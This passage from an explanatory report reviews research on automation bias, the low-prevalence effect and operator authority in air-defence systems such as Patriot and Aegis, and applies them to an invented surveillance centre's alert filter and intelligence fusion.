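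*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly, by about 1.8 standard deviations, towards answering that there was no target. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. People in effect require more evidence before they report a target, and many also stop searching sooner.

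A filter can help reviewers spot genuine items by raising the share of these items in what they see from one in 20,000 to about one in 13. That is still rare by the standards of visual search experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. If the centre's analysts missed 30 per cent of the 30 genuine items they opened, they would find 21 of the day's 50.

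Some types of genuine alert can also be much rarer than genuine alerts overall. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A type of plot that made up one in a hundred of the centre's genuine alerts would appear in 0.075 per cent of all alerts, or about once every three days across the whole team.

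The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and co-authors found a larger effect when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count milder cases as targets when clear ones became scarce. The centre's analysts seldom learn how a case ended, so in a quiet month they might find a fertiliser order suspicious that they would have dismissed in a busy one.

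A separate problem is that vigilance declines with time on watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after the first half-hour. A jump was gone if the observer missed it, but an image in a screening task stays until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. An analyst reading a stored message is like the screener, whereas an operator watching a live radar picture is closer to Mackworth's observers. But operators also tend to have more to do than those observers did. Wohleber et al. (2019) note in *Vigilance and Automation* that people who control several drones must switch between subtasks with automated support, unlike participants in the standard vigilance experiment.

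### Following a wrong answer

Commission errors were even more common than omission errors in Skitka's study. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although an accurate gauge or map in front of them contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Professionals also follow wrong suggestions from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The radiologists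 could see the whole image, so the wrong suggestions misled them without hiding any evidence. A filter can mislead reviewers both by withholding evidence and by labelling what remains as suspicious.

An organisation can make the same mistake on a much larger scale. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Managers trusted the software even though that meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

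Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it in national security decisions. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, some with a human adviser and some with an AI one. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The task's difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected reliance. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not assign their level of knowledge, so the study does not prove that a course in AI would change a person's reliance in the same way. It does suggest caution in assuming that analysts will judge the filter well after a brief introduction to AI.

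PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an assistant that was sometimes wrong, half of them under a 30-second limit. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the assistant under it. This is a reason to worry about giving reviewers one minute for each of the centre's lower-ranked alerts.

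### Overseeing current AI systems

Modern AI agents produce finished work, and reviewers have to find what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79 per cent of the failures with a recorded confidence rating, they were confident or very confident that their solution met every requirement.

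The passing check was equivalent to a silent alarm and the defective code to a wrong answer, so this experiment combines the last two effects. It also measures how quickly the effect of a warning fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference may be smaller. But if scrutiny does fade this fast, an analyst who catches the filter making an error may be no more careful the next day.

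Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of how well they had reviewed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when each rating was compared with that person's usual rating. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they left unfixed, though some of that time presumably went on the repair. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

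*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups and gave one group deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. That group's diagnostic score, averaged over all six cases, was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment, so the loss on the three cases with wrong advice was probably larger.

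### Whether people improve on the machine

People can trust machines too little as well as too much. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants on average gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise found that people made poor use of an accurate aid (d′ = 3), and combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

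These results are consistent with automation bias. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad, and can do worse than the machine alone. Clinical trials show that the way people and AI are combined matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself, and a later trial that found a modest improvement. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support increased the probability of an accurate decision about tenfold, while incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were alone.

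People add most when they have information the machine lacks. The European reviewers who rejected at least five of every six passenger matches were removing errors that the computer had missed and may have been unable to detect. A reviewer who only rechecks the features that produced the score can add much less.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction. The centre already automates the lowest-scoring cases, but automating the highest-scoring ones would risk wrongful detentions.

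### Testing the remedies

Training has reduced some errors but not others. All the physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not remove the bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced it. In a later study, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system failed to flag). Working in pairs reduced neither.

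Training on ordinary traffic may be more worthwhile. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices taught to recognise 14 categories of harmless object, instead of weapons, could then search bags effectively. The centre could train its analysts in a similar way by having them read unflagged messages for a few hours.

**Explanations** of the machine's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to the evidence reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An explanation of why the filter flagged three fertiliser orders would be accurate and persuasive but would leave out the farm.

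In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may not help if people fear blame only for overriding the machine. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which recording people on video improved detection generally but did not reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Rewards may do more than observation to help people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved their detection, though rarity still had the stronger influence.

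**Forced delay** gives people more time but no reason to use it. Wolfe's group tried it for rare targets, and the prevalence effect persisted. Delay works better when it interrupts the habit of accepting advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs on 199 people: making them wait for the AI's suggestion, showing it only on request, and requiring **an independent first judgement** before revealing it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

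The centre could hide the score and the reason for an alert until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This would add almost no time to a 12-minute review. She would still know that the filter had flagged the item, so her view would not be fully independent, and the change could not restore the letting agent's message.

The most promising way to help people find rare targets is to add known ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in a tenth of the displays. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 test displays, or "probes", to a block of 250 and revealed the answer after each probe. This improvement was in the other displays, and false alarms did not increase significantly. It made no significant difference whether the probes came in one burst or throughout the block. Later experiments suggested that probes work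 by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly help people find targets similar to those in the probes. In earlier work by Wolfe, bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but increased false alarms.

Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. If the centre inserted 20 old genuine messages a day, they would displace 20 alerts, which would include a genuine one about once every three or four days. The inserted messages would make up for this loss if they improved the analysts' detection of the remaining genuine alerts by about one percentage point. However, they would do little to help analysts detect a new kind of threat, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Evidence on double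 reading is also mixed, and having two analysts read each alert would halve the number that the centre's team could review.

### From students to trained crews

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, working for an hour or two with little at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight relies heavily on controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that this has left a gap between research and practice.

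Experience protects people more against wrong AI answers than against the prevalence effect, in which they miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professional radiologists and security officers were less prone to the prevalence effect than novices. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study of newly trained airport screeners who searched five sets of bags. They did better on the fourth set, where banned objects were common, and kept some of the gain when the objects became rare again. Experience did help Dratsch's radiologists resist wrong AI answers. In a simulation with only 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior residents were much less susceptible to wrong AI estimates.

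The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the prevalence effect by giving constant feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in the smaller studies, a possible sign that journals favour striking results. Experimenters also plant errors at higher rates than any organisation would tolerate. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers had not planted errors, so the trial does not show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

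Laboratory experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because a session of an hour or two cannot reproduce the years a crew may work with a good system before it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the higher it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and argues that more capable automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed. It also recommends measuring how well oversight works in practice. The centre could do this by recording how many of its probes each analyst recognises, and how that number changes over a shift and over months in which the filter makes no obvious mistake.

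## Operator authority: lessons from air defence

An analyst or soldier who notices that a machine is wrong can correct it only if they are allowed to. Operator authority is what a person may decide, approve, change or stop without asking anyone else. Air-defence units divide this authority more explicitly than most organisations because a mistake can kill people within seconds. Inquiries have examined in detail what happened when this division of authority failed.

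### Four powers

An air-defence system keeps a track of each object it detects, which is a record of the object's position, movement and assigned identity. Between the first radar signal and the launch of a missile, four powers matter:

- to identify a track as friendly, hostile or unknown;
- to approve an engagement, which means firing on the track;
- to change the machine's mode or the rules it follows;
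- to stop the machine, even after it has begun an engagement.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only who approves an engagement and who can stop it. They don't specify who identified the track or who chose the operating mode, which can matter more to the result.

The crew or the software uses identification criteria to label a track. According to Kahn and colleagues, both Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, use the track's location, speed and electronic emissions. Both systems also use "identification friend or foe" (IFF), an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

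Weapons control orders then determine which labels permit firing. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The difference matters most for unknown tracks. If a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment fails, a crew under weapons free may fire at it, whereas a crew under weapons tight must first find evidence that it is hostile.

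Commanders can also keep the power to approve engagements at a higher headquarters. In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains that the Army's Patriot batteries work under the operational control of the Air Force, which can let them fire on their own authority or make them ask first.

On Aegis ships, officers can delegate some powers to the software in advance through sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Kahn and colleagues describe several. Identification doctrine labels tracks automatically. "Auto SM" doctrine picks out threatening tracks but leaves the firing to a person. "Auto-Special" doctrine fires on any track that meets set parameters unless someone stops it. Officers who activate Auto-Special approve an engagement before they know what the target will be, much as the rule-setter at the invented centre decides about messages that nobody has sent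 yet.

Another rule set, Drop-Track, filters out tracks that match the criteria for errors such as weather clutter, removing them from the operators' screens. Even an officer with full authority to identify, approve and stop cannot use it on a track that has been removed.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot can engage a target in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

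Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from a contractor's engineer that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit there, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

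That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. How well it worked is disputed. Bode and Watts cite official figures that Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but also a congressional report that put the share at less than 9 per cent. The Army was nevertheless confident after the war. It reduced the training and experience of its crews, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn and colleagues found. Ten years earlier, Hawley had argued in an unpublished paper against relying on automatic mode.

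His main criticism was that the mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where operators could influence the engagement logic while it was running. An operator might want the software to fire at ballistic missiles by itself but to ask before firing at anything that could be an aircraft. If the operator can only switch the whole mode on or off, getting more say over aircraft means giving up the mode's speed against missiles.

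### The loss of a British Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew.

Patriot units had no general role against aircraft in that war, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and launched.

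The battery was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but the crew had authority to fire in self-defence once the software labelled the track an anti-radiation missile. People still approved the engagement, but the label had largely determined their decision.

Bode and Watts quote the British inquiry's finding that the classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also make an aircraft more likely to meet them. The contributing factors listed by the inquiry also included the crew's training, the Patriot system's firing doctrine, the battery's isolation from other units and the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment.

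The crew had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Extra time would have helped only if the crew had another source of information to check. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share data or match up their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Even its closest link, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

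US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against enemy missiles, and two were fratricides, the military term for attacks on one's own or allied forces. (The other victim was the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the Patriot crews engaged as a ballistic missile.) The fratricide rate was therefore 18 per cent, though with so few cases it could be very different in another war. The other 82 per cent is the precision of Patriot's shots, which would be very good for the centre's alerts. But a false alarm at the centre takes up 12 minutes of an analyst's time before it can hurt anyone, whereas Patriot's two errors killed three people.

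### Crews trained to trust the system

After the fratricides, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's team put less blame on the operators than on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crews did not learn this from their training or procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, while the Army assumed, without testing it, that operators could make up for the software's errors. Crews practised fixed drills instead of difficult cases, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Bode and Watts cite a source that describes the officer who made the decision about the Tornado as a 22-year-old second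 lieutenant fresh out of training. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

These crews had the power to refuse an engagement but little practice using it. Hawley says that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. An accurate chart of who may approve an engagement can therefore still mislead readers about who controls it.

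### Moving approval to a higher level

After the second fratricide, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people who presumably knew more about where friendly aircraft were, and who did not believe a missile was heading for them.

But a ballistic missile can arrive before a battery can request and receive permission to fire. In Hawley's view, the change "took Patriot out of the fight". The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The new rule therefore did no harm that time, but nobody found out whether it would have let a missile through.

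The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. Like a higher alert threshold, the restriction reduces false alarms at the risk of more misses, but it does not by itself improve identification. If a battery mistakenly reports an anti-radiation missile and headquarters has no independent information about the track, headquarters may approve the mistake.

To give crews a better view of the airspace, the Army also revised the software and tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post, similar in concept to an Aegis cruiser's combat room. If the team could identify tracks more accurately and still act in time, it would take over firing decisions from the battery's two-person crew in a van. Hawley's staff observed the test and found that fratricides, and the dropped or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Part of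 the problem was that the soldiers had not been trained well enough for a fair test of the new arrangement.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and its training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question how the system had classified a track. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had spent years urging changes that the Army did not adopt, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Army's own board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained crews to work with the automation.

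### How the Navy uses Aegis

Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, but the Navy has given people a larger role in identifying aircraft. Several qualified sailors help with identification, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also stresses that the equipment can fail and that the sailors on watch are responsible. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the system's decisions while the Navy's favoured human ones.

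However, giving people a larger role does not always lead to more caution. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors not to rely on IFF. The same passage said they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. A crew could follow that rule, make every decision itself and still fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The default assumption about an unknown track can matter as much as whether a person or the software labels it.

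### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire if they believed their ships were under threat.

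The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They told the captain it was descending, although the ship's system showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace part of the confusion to the airliner's track number. Aegis had automatically changed it from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong plane. A senior officer in the control room could have checked the altitude but did not. Four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire.

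Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues say it did. But according to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that the system could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data through a link between the ships. Its captain did not order an attack, because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority to act quickly on his own crew's assessment. That assessment was wrong, but he did not need agreement from anyone who had reached a different one before firing.

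### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces expected retaliation. The unit had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

According to a commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose account Bode and Watts draw on, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and asked for permission to fire. The request did not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data, and fired.

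The Revolutionary Guards had an interest in presenting the disaster as one person's mistake. But if the account is right, the approval requirement did not protect the passengers. Either no rule told the operator what to do without an answer, or the operator broke it. Holding fire is the obvious default when the target could be an airliner, though it would have left the unit and whatever it was defending exposed if the target had been a cruise missile. Someone has to choose between those risks beforehand, because an operator who has ten seconds and cannot reach command cannot do it well.

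### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18F fighters for anti-ship missiles, shooting one down over the Red Sea and narrowly missing the other. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was helping to defend against drones and missiles from the Houthis in Yemen. The crew of the downed jet ejected and survived.

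The Navy released its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Nobody had told the sailors on watch that IFF was not working. They had come on duty in a shift change while the jets were returning, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The jets were labelled "unknown", and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times. An aircraft that fails to answer an IFF challenge may be hostile, but a missing reply means almost nothing if the equipment is broken. Without knowing about the fault, the sailors could not distinguish between the two cases.

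U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, a Navy term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group, so its crew had little chance to practise with the rest of the group. Investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had lost track of the situation, and that his team could not help him understand it again. He had the authority to fire, but he depended on his juniors to tell him what they knew.

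The power to stop the ship from firing did not work well either. Air Force Times reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer supervising the battle did not order the ship to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had launched its two missiles about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch.

The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other ships too. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess the total risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency. If someone at his level had done so, they could have imposed stricter conditions for firing until the IFF worked.

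### Has practice lowered the standard of control?

Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have added automation to air defence in small steps over several decades and have come to accept a smaller role for operators as normal, without openly deciding to. Many of the short-range systems in their catalogue can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. An operator may formally keep the final decision but have too little time, information or understanding to make it properly. When something goes wrong, officials tend to blame human error and leave the design unchanged. Bode and Watts fear that accepting this smaller role is setting a standard that could undermine any treaty requiring meaningful human control.

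The US Army first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but less than 20 years later it was the default. Hawley wrote in 2017 that for roughly 20 years air-defence systems had been supposed to operate under "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials and developers thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls met the requirement.

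Other evidence fits Bode and Watts's argument less well. The crew of the Vincennes was heavily involved in identifying the airliner and made the fatal mistake themselves, so more human involvement in the past did not always mean better control. After 2003, the Air Force required specific permission for every Patriot shot, a stricter standard, at least on paper. Bode and Watts also rely heavily on accidents, which show how control fails but not how often crews prevent accidents, since cases where a crew correctly holds its fire are rarely studied.

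Defenders of automation reply that some attacks leave no time for closer control, and Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees. In a saturation attack, an enemy launches too many missiles at once for people to approve every shot in time. Operators who trust the system too little can also interfere with it. Hesitation can get people killed, as the attack on the Stark showed. Its crew had been watching the Iraqi jet for an hour, and its captain had decided not to fire.

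This is a good reason not to require approval for each shot in a mass attack, but a much weaker reason to leave automatic mode on at other times. Over Iraq in 2003, attacks were few enough that commanders had time between them to consider whether the mode was suitable with so many friendly aircraft flying. If people cannot control individual shots, they have to control the system by deciding where, when and against which kinds of track it may fire without approval, and by withdrawing that permission when conditions change. Like the rule-setter's control at the centre, this cannot save a particular aircraft that happens to fit the rules.

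### An authority table for a filter

An organisation that uses a filter can set out its own division of authority in a table. For each power, the table should name who holds it, what they need to know and what happens if they do not act in time. The centre's might look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What they need | If they are unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an item is genuine | Reviewer | The item, the filter's known blind spots and a list of current faults | The item stays "unreviewed" and does not become "cleared" |
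| Pass an alert to the police | Reviewer, plus a second analyst if it could lead to a detention | Some evidence from outside the filter | Hold the alert; if lives may be at risk, send it marked "unconfirmed" |
| Change a rule for discarding items | Rule-setter, with the director's agreement | An estimate of what the new rule would remove | The old rule stays in force |
| Change the threshold | Director | The expected alerts and misses, and the staff available | The threshold stays within limits the director has already approved |
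| Pause a discarding rule | Any reviewer, for up to a day | A stated reason | The pause starts at once, and the rule-setter reviews it later |

The requirement for outside evidence is a response to the Tornado case. If the police can detain a man urgently because the filter labels him a possible bomb-maker, the filter has in effect widened their authority. A reviewer who has to find one fact elsewhere, such as the man's job, has a chance to notice if the label is wrong. The second analyst should read the file before hearing the reviewer's conclusion, or the two may share a mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

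Having the director approve every alert that reviewers want to forward would be simpler, but it would repeat the Air Force's problem. At 60 alerts a day, the director would have eight minutes for each, even with no other work, whereas the reviewers had 12. Sending only the most serious cases to a second person is more realistic. If ten of the 60 could lead to a detention, checking them would take an analyst two hours, and the team would open ten fewer alerts that day.

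Every shift change should include the list of current faults. If a telephone company's data stops arriving, a reviewer who does not know this may think a suspect has stopped making calls, just as the sailors on the Gettysburg read too much into a missing IFF reply. Whoever discovers a fault should be required to report it, and somebody should have the authority to tighten the rules for passing on alerts until it is fixed.

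Temporary powers need an end date. In an emergency, the director might let the filter send its highest-scoring alerts straight to the police. Unless that permission expires automatically, it could become the normal arrangement, as automatic mode did for Patriot. The power to pause a discarding rule also needs a limit, because while the rule is paused the centre would be storing mail about people who have nothing to do with any investigation. Whichever independent body authorises the centre's work should approve that power in advance.

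The centre should also check whether people use their powers. Test alerts that ought to be refused would help show whether a reviewer who forwards everything is still judging the alerts, and would give reviewers practice in refusing.

The centre's reviewer could have refused to pass on the three messages about fertiliser when she read them. But neither she nor anyone else on her shift had the power to pause the rule about commercial mail while she looked into the man. If the centre had drawn up a table, the cell for that power would have been empty, and someone might have asked why before the letting agent's message arrived.

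## Intelligence fusion: what reaches the analyst and what is lost

At the invented centre, nobody could recover the letting agent's message because a rule had discarded it. Analysts can also miss information that is still in storage when software combines reports from several sources into one picture, a process known as fusion. The analyst sees one symbol on a map or one score, and may have no way to tell how many sources it is based on, how old they are or whether anyone disputed them.

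### From separate reports to one picture

The best-known description of fusion comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body whose data fusion group drew up a model in the 1980s. Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and Franklin White published a revision in 1999, which has five levels:

- Level 0 detects signals, such as a radar echo.
- Level 1 estimates where each object is, how it is moving and what it is.
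- Level 2 works out how the objects relate to each other.
- Level 3 estimates what they may do next and what the effects would be. The original model called this "threat refinement".
- Level 4 adjusts the process itself, for instance by pointing a sensor at something that seems important.

The levels classify tasks, and a system need not perform them in order.

Suppose the centre starts to fuse its alerts with police and border records, and the man who ordered the fertiliser is Jon Keller. The software first has to align the records, or put them in the same terms. The supplier recorded the order in local time, the telephone company uses universal time, and a border officer typed the surname as "Kellar". If the software gets the time difference wrong, Keller may seem to have been in two towns at once.

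Next, the software decides which records concern the same person. It may wrongly merge two people's records, so that another man's trip to a war zone appears in Keller's file, or it may split one person's records between two files. Software often scores each possible match and joins the records if the score is above a threshold, which someone has to set too. The crew of the USS Vincennes had trouble at this step when Aegis gave the airliner's original track number to another aircraft.

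The software then estimates identity by weighing the evidence for each possible label, such as "farmer" or "bomb-maker". The Patriot system made an error in this kind of estimate when it classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile.

Inferring intent is usually the least certain step, because no sensor can measure intent. The software compares Keller's purchases, calls and journeys with patterns that people have specified or a model has learned. If it has merged two men's records, it infers the intent of someone who does not exist. Level 4 can then compound the error, because a high score leads the centre to collect more about Keller, which makes it more likely to find something that fits the pattern.

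### One source counted twice

Fusion can greatly improve accuracy, as the earlier calculation with two filters showed, but only to the extent that each source adds new information. At the centre's usual threshold, 30 of 400 alerts are genuine, so the odds that Keller's alert is genuine are 30 to 370, or 0.081, a probability of 7.5 per cent. An informant then tells the centre that Keller is planning an attack. If the centre is ten times as likely to receive such a tip about a real plotter as about an innocent man, the odds rise to 0.81, a probability of 45 per cent.

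The same informant has also talked to the police. An officer rewrites the tip in his own words and sends it to the centre without identifying the source. The software treats this as an independent report and multiplies the odds by ten again, which gives 8.1, or 89 per cent. The correct formula is:

odds after = odds before × L(first report) × L(second report, given the first)

Here L is a report's likelihood ratio, which is 10 for the informant's tip. Once the centre has that tip, the police version is equally likely to arrive whether or not Keller is a plotter, so the last factor is 1 and the probability should stay at 45 per cent. Of 100 people in Keller's position, the software's result would imply that 11 were innocent when 55 were.

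The opposite error is just as easy to make. If two informants who have never met each report Keller, 89 per cent is correct. But if the software files one report under "Keller" and the other under "Kellar", each file shows only 45 per cent.

| What the centre has | Software shows | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| One informant's report | 45% | 45% |
| Reports from two independent informants, joined | 89% | 89% |
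| One informant's report and a copy of it | 89% | 45% |
| Reports from two independent informants, in separate files | 45% in each file | 89% |
| A copy that remains after the centre has withdrawn the original as false | 45% | 7.5% |

A reviewer who sees a figure of 89 per cent cannot tell whether she has two sources or one. Reading the reports more carefully will not help much, because two versions of the same tip will agree, and the officer's rewording makes them seem independent. She needs their provenance, a record of where each report came from and what happened to it before it reached her. Without it, she also cannot remove all the effects of a source who turns out to be lying.

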